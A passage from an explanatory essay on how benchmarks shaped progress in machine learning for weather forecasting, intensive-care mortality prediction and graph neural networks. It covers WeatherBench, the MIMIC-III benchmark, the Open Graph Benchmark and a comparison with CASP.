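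WeatherBench 2 was therefore partly a response to the advance. It tests every model on forecasts started in 2020, compares them on the same 1.5-degree grid, and reports errors for eight quantities, including wind, humidity and rain. Rasp and colleagues avoided a single ranking because different users need different things from a forecast.

### What the weather scores reward

The squared error in the formula favours blurred forecasts. Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns, with equal chances, and lower the pressure there by 10 units. A forecaster who picks a town is exactly right half the time and wrong by 10 in both towns otherwise, so the average squared error is 50. A forecaster who predicts a drop of 5 in both towns is always wrong by 5, so the average squared error is lower, at 25, even though the predicted weather never happens.

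Weather services avoid this by running an ensemble of forecasts from slightly different starting points, so that users can see several possible outcomes. The first WeatherBench could score only single forecasts, a gap that *WeatherBench Probability* (2022) tried to fill. WeatherBench 2 scores ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = E|X − Y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Y is the outcome, X and X′ are two random members of the ensemble, and E is the average. The first term penalises members that are far from the outcome, and the second rewards spread. Lower scores are better. In either town, an ensemble with half its members predicting a drop of 10 and half predicting none scores 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. Picking one town scores 5 on average, as does predicting 5 for both, so the honest forecast now scores best.

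For forecasts more than three to six days ahead, the average of ECMWF's ensemble had a lower squared error than the best single forecasts from learned models, even though that average is also blurred and isn't a realistic picture of the weather.

The comparison with ECMWF is also slightly uneven, because most of the learned models start from ERA5. ERA5's estimate for midnight uses observations from up to nine hours later, while a real forecast can use only about three hours of later observations. GraphCast's developers found that its errors were up to 5% larger when it started at a time for which ERA5 uses fewer hours of later observations. WeatherBench 2 therefore also includes versions of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast that start from the data ECMWF had at the time, as well as an older physical model that starts from ERA5.

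Another objection to using ERA5 as the truth is that a physical model produced it. Its rainfall figures sometimes differ a lot from rain gauge measurements. *WeatherReal* (2024), a benchmark from Microsoft, instead scores forecasts against weather station observations, on the grounds that people experience weather at particular places. But stations are unevenly spread, so WeatherReal lacks some of ERA5's global coverage.

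Most of the people who made WeatherBench 2 work for Google, which also built GraphCast and another of the models the benchmark ranks. Three others work for ECMWF, whose forecast is the baseline. Neither organisation is neutral, but anyone can repeat the calculation because the data and scoring code are public.

ECMWF began issuing forecasts from a learned model, AIFS, in February 2025, alongside its physical one. The first WeatherBench is no longer useful for identifying the best forecast, but it is still a convenient dataset. *Prequential posteriors* (2025), for example, used an 8 × 16 patch of it over Europe to test a statistical method.

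### Hospital records

Hospitals record patients' heart rates, laboratory results and treatments over time, and many researchers have tried to use these records to predict which patients will die or get worse. Their studies used to define the problem differently. One might predict death within 30 days and another death in hospital, and each would exclude different patients. In a 2017 case study, Alistair Johnson and colleagues found large differences of this kind among published mortality studies. Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, add that the advantage these papers had reported for neural networks often reversed when Johnson's team reproduced the work.

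The raw material for a benchmark already existed. MIMIC-III is a collection of anonymised intensive-care records from a hospital in Boston, open to researchers who accept its conditions. In 2017 Hrayr Harutyunyan and colleagues turned it into a benchmark with a fixed split into training and test patients and four tasks:

- whether a patient will die in hospital, based on the first 48 hours of intensive care
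- whether the patient will die within the next 24 hours, asked again every hour
- how long the patient will stay, in ten categories
- which of 25 groups of diseases the patient has

The metric for the first two is AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived (random guessing scores 0.5).

Three years later, Bellamy, Beam and Celi (2020), in *Evaluating Progress on Machine Learning for Longitudinal Electronic Healthcare Data*, checked how researchers had used the benchmark. It had about 190 citations, but only 19 of the citing papers had tested models on exactly the same set-up. Some of the rest cited it only as background, and others had changed the test in ways that made their scores incomparable, for instance by splitting the patients or cleaning the data differently, or by leaving some patients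 out. A rival benchmark on the same records had about 80 citations, but it offered six sets of input data and eight definitions of mortality, so two papers that used it seldom ran the same test.

Bellamy and colleagues then plotted the best score from each comparable paper against time. None of the four tasks had a statistically significant trend. They also compared simple logistic regression with the most common neural networks. These are the average scores for one of them, the LSTM, which reads a record step by step:

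| Task | Logistic regression | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital (AUROC) | 0.834 | 0.850 |
| Death within 24 hours (AUROC) | 0.870 | 0.898 |
| Disease groups (average AUROC) | 0.738 | 0.770 |
| Length of stay (agreement beyond chance) | 0.385 | 0.439 |

The network was significantly better at the two tasks in the middle rows, though not by much.

This is weaker evidence of stagnation than it may seem. Only three of the 19 papers covered length of stay and only five covered death within 24 hours, and a trend through so few points would have to be very steep to be statistically significant. Some authors were trying to make models easier to interpret, not more accurate. Three years is also a short time compared with the 24 years CASP ran before methods got most folds right.

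Models may also have had little room to improve. Suppose half the patients have a 5% risk of dying and half have a 25% risk, and a model knows each patient's risk exactly. Many high-risk patients will survive and some low-risk ones will die, so the model's AUROC is only 0.70, and no better model is possible. Nobody knows the highest achievable AUROC for real patients. Bellamy and colleagues point out that doctors can label X-rays, which gives a rough idea of what is achievable, but predicting a death has no similar check. Deaths in intensive care also depend on decisions by families and doctors, which the records may not explain.

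### Does the choice of test change the answer?

The lack of a shared set-up would be a serious problem if the ranking of methods changed with every choice of patients and task. In September 2026, Pollet and McDermott tested whether it does. They used AI coding agents to re-implement twelve prediction methods in a common format, then ran them on records from MIMIC-IV (the successor to MIMIC-III) and the newer NWICU. For each source they had ten tasks written by experts and ten generated at random. A random task might be to predict whether an arbitrary code would appear in a patient's record within an arbitrary number of days.

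Pollet and McDermott compared the order of the twelve methods, by average AUROC, between every two of the four settings. Any two settings agreed on the order of 76% to 92% of the 66 pairs of methods, or about 50 to 61 pairs, where chance would give half. Even the random tasks produced a ranking similar to that from the experts' tasks.

Agreement was weaker for individual tasks. About one comparison in six went against the average order on the experts' tasks, compared with about one in ten on the random tasks. Some of these exceptions may be systematic. The model MOTOR learns to predict when an event will next occur, while MEDS-EIC-AR learns to predict the next entry in the record. MOTOR seemed to do relatively better on questions about the more distant future, but the pattern was statistically significant in only one of the two collections. A hospital choosing a model for one purpose therefore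 still needs a test of that purpose, while someone asking which methods tend to work has more freedom in choosing test tasks.

A version of gradient-boosted trees, a technique already available at the start of the decade studied, came first in all four settings. On MIMIC-IV, it used about six million automatically generated features. An older model of the same type, which used a short list of measurements chosen by clinicians, did much worse. The winner's advantage over the neural networks may therefore come as much from how it represents the records as from the trees themselves.

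McDermott helped build both that winner and MEDS-EIC-AR, which came second in three settings and third in the other. He and Pollet gave every method the same kind of agent and the same checks, but they didn't consult the original authors, and a method's own developers are more likely to notice errors in it. This could bias the ranking more than the agreement between settings, although a faulty re-implementation would do badly in every setting and so add to the agreement. They also didn't systematically repeat the runs with different random seeds.

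Researchers have since proposed broader benchmarks for health records, such as EHRSHOT, which has 15 tasks and isn't limited to intensive care. But Pollet and McDermott still describe a field in which people struggle to reproduce each other's tasks or reuse each other's code.

### Graph networks

A graph is a set of items, called nodes, with links between them. In CORA, a popular small dataset, the nodes are scientific papers and the links are citations. The task is to work out each paper's subject from its words and links, given the subjects of only a few papers. A graph neural network does this by combining each node's information with that of its neighbours.

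By 2018 this field had the shared tests that many others lacked. Nearly everyone used the same three citation datasets, with the same division into training, validation and test papers. In *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018) thought this had become part of the problem. If every author tunes a method on one small split, the winner may just be the one that best suits that split.

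They compared four well-known types of network with identical training and tuning procedures. First they used the customary split, and then another random one of the same size. The accuracies were, in percent:

| Network | CORA, usual split | CORA, other split | CiteSeer, usual split | CiteSeer, other split | PubMed, usual split | PubMed, other split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9 | 79.0 | 69.5 | 68.6 | 79.0 | 69.5 |
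| GAT | 82.8 | 77.9 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 77.0 | 69.5 |
| MoNet | 82.2 | 77.9 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 77.7 | 70.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 77.4 | 74.5 | 67.0 | 63.1 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

The winner changed with the split on all three datasets. On CORA and CiteSeer, GAT led with the usual split, while GCN, an older and simpler network, led with the other split. On PubMed, GCN went from first place with the usual split to a tie for last with the other.

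The remedy was to average over many splits. Shchur and colleagues added five more datasets and used 100 random splits of each dataset, with 20 training runs per split. GAT, GCN and MoNet finished within half a point of each other on CORA, less than the typical variation of 1.3 points. GCN did best on average over all eight datasets, and the more sophisticated networks had no clear advantage.

Some of the averages hide occasional very poor results. On a dataset of photography products from Amazon, GAT's typical accuracy was close to that of the other models, but it fell below 40% in 138 of 2,000 runs. An author who published only one run would probably have missed this.

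Networks that use both words and links still usually beat methods that use only one of them, which supports the broader conclusion of earlier work. But on the full version of CORA, two variants of GraphSAGE got about 41% right, while a classic method that ignores the words and spreads known labels along the links got 51%.

### The Open Graph Benchmark and its critics

In 2020 Weihua Hu and colleagues released the Open Graph Benchmark, which dealt with several of these problems. Its datasets are much larger, and they are split into training and test data in ways that resemble real use. One contains 2.4 million Amazon products, linked if customers bought them together, and the task is to predict each product's category. Models train on the best-selling 8%, since a shop would probably label its popular products first, and are tested on less popular ones. In a similar dataset of scientific papers,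 models train on older papers and predict the subjects of newer ones. To appear in the public ranking, researchers must average their results over ten runs and release their code.

The test answers are public, however, and authors score their own models. A later contest by the same team kept some answers hidden. Simple methods also did better than many expected. Within months, Qian Huang and colleagues combined basic classifiers with the old idea of spreading labels along links, and matched or beat much larger graph networks on several datasets.

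Older habits continued after the new benchmark appeared. *Simple GNNs with Low Rank Non-parametric Aggregators* (2023) warns that researchers who test on a newer, more balanced split of some popular graph datasets may score higher than older models did on earlier splits, and mistake the difference for an advance. Very simple linear models, with hardly any tuning, reached roughly 85% or more of the best published accuracy on each dataset. *Graph as a feature* (2024) reports that small differences in set-up between papers are still common, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a new design from that of a new test.

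Maya Bechler-Speicher and colleagues went further in a 2025 position paper, *Graph Learning Will Lose Relevance Due To Poor Benchmarks*. They argue that the field focuses too much on a few kinds of data, such as flat drawings of molecules, and too little on problems where graphs could matter more, such as chip design or company databases. They also argue that in many benchmarks the graph represents the underlying problem poorly, and that testing is fragmented and too focused on accuracy.

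It is unclear whether better benchmarks would make graph networks more useful. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues believe that people haven't found the right applications because they test on the wrong data. They may be right, but chip designers and database companies may already have methods that work better than graph networks. In that case a new benchmark would mainly confirm this, which would still be worth knowing.

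### Comparing the four

The table compares the benchmarks on five qualities that might persuade people to adopt a test or help them make progress with it. Some entries are matters of judgement.

| | CASP | WeatherBench 1 and 2 | MIMIC-III benchmark | Open Graph Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden answers | Yes, new ones each round | No | No | No, except in a later contest |
| Neutral referee | Yes, independent assessors | No, but public scoring code | No | No, but public code for each entry |
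| Strong rival that doesn't rely on machine learning | Older physics-based methods | The best physical forecast | None | Label spreading, added later |
| Metric that users care about | Largely, for single proteins | Largely, but it can reward blurring | Partly, since a good ranking of risks may not improve care | Varies by dataset |
| Upkeep | Permanent organisers, uncertain funding | A company team and a website | Little beyond the published data and code | The original team and a public ranking |

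Hidden answers may help explain why people used CASP as intended but mostly didn't use the MIMIC-III benchmark that way. A CASP entrant can't drop awkward proteins from the test or split the data differently, because the organisers hold the structures and the assessors calculate the scores. With MIMIC-III, every researcher has all the records and can make changes that seem sensible for their own project. Researchers were also free to change the WeatherBench test, and the developers of the best models changed it.

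But WeatherBench had neither hidden answers nor a neutral referee, and forecasts still improved dramatically, so a field can make great progress without them. They may still be useful, since the weather services' long experience with scoring may have partly substituted for them, and anyone can check a forecast against the next day's weather.

Proteins and weather have several things in common, and any of them could explain why their benchmarks fared differently from those for hospital records and graphs. Both had a strong rival method and people who maintained the test. Both also had enormous public archives that scientists had built up over decades for other purposes. And both follow physical laws, while a death in intensive care partly depends on what people decide. The five qualities in the table alone allow 32 combinations of yes and no, so four cases are too few to separate their effects.

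None of the cases has a control either. For example, no second field of protein research had the same archive and computers but no CASP. Upkeep could also be a result of success, since funders and companies are more willing to maintain a test when the work on it is going well.

The choice of cases makes this worse, because CASP and WeatherBench are famous largely for what happened after they were created. The same table made in 2014 would have shown that CASP had hidden answers, independent assessors and twenty years of careful upkeep, but that computers still couldn't correctly predict how most proteins fold.
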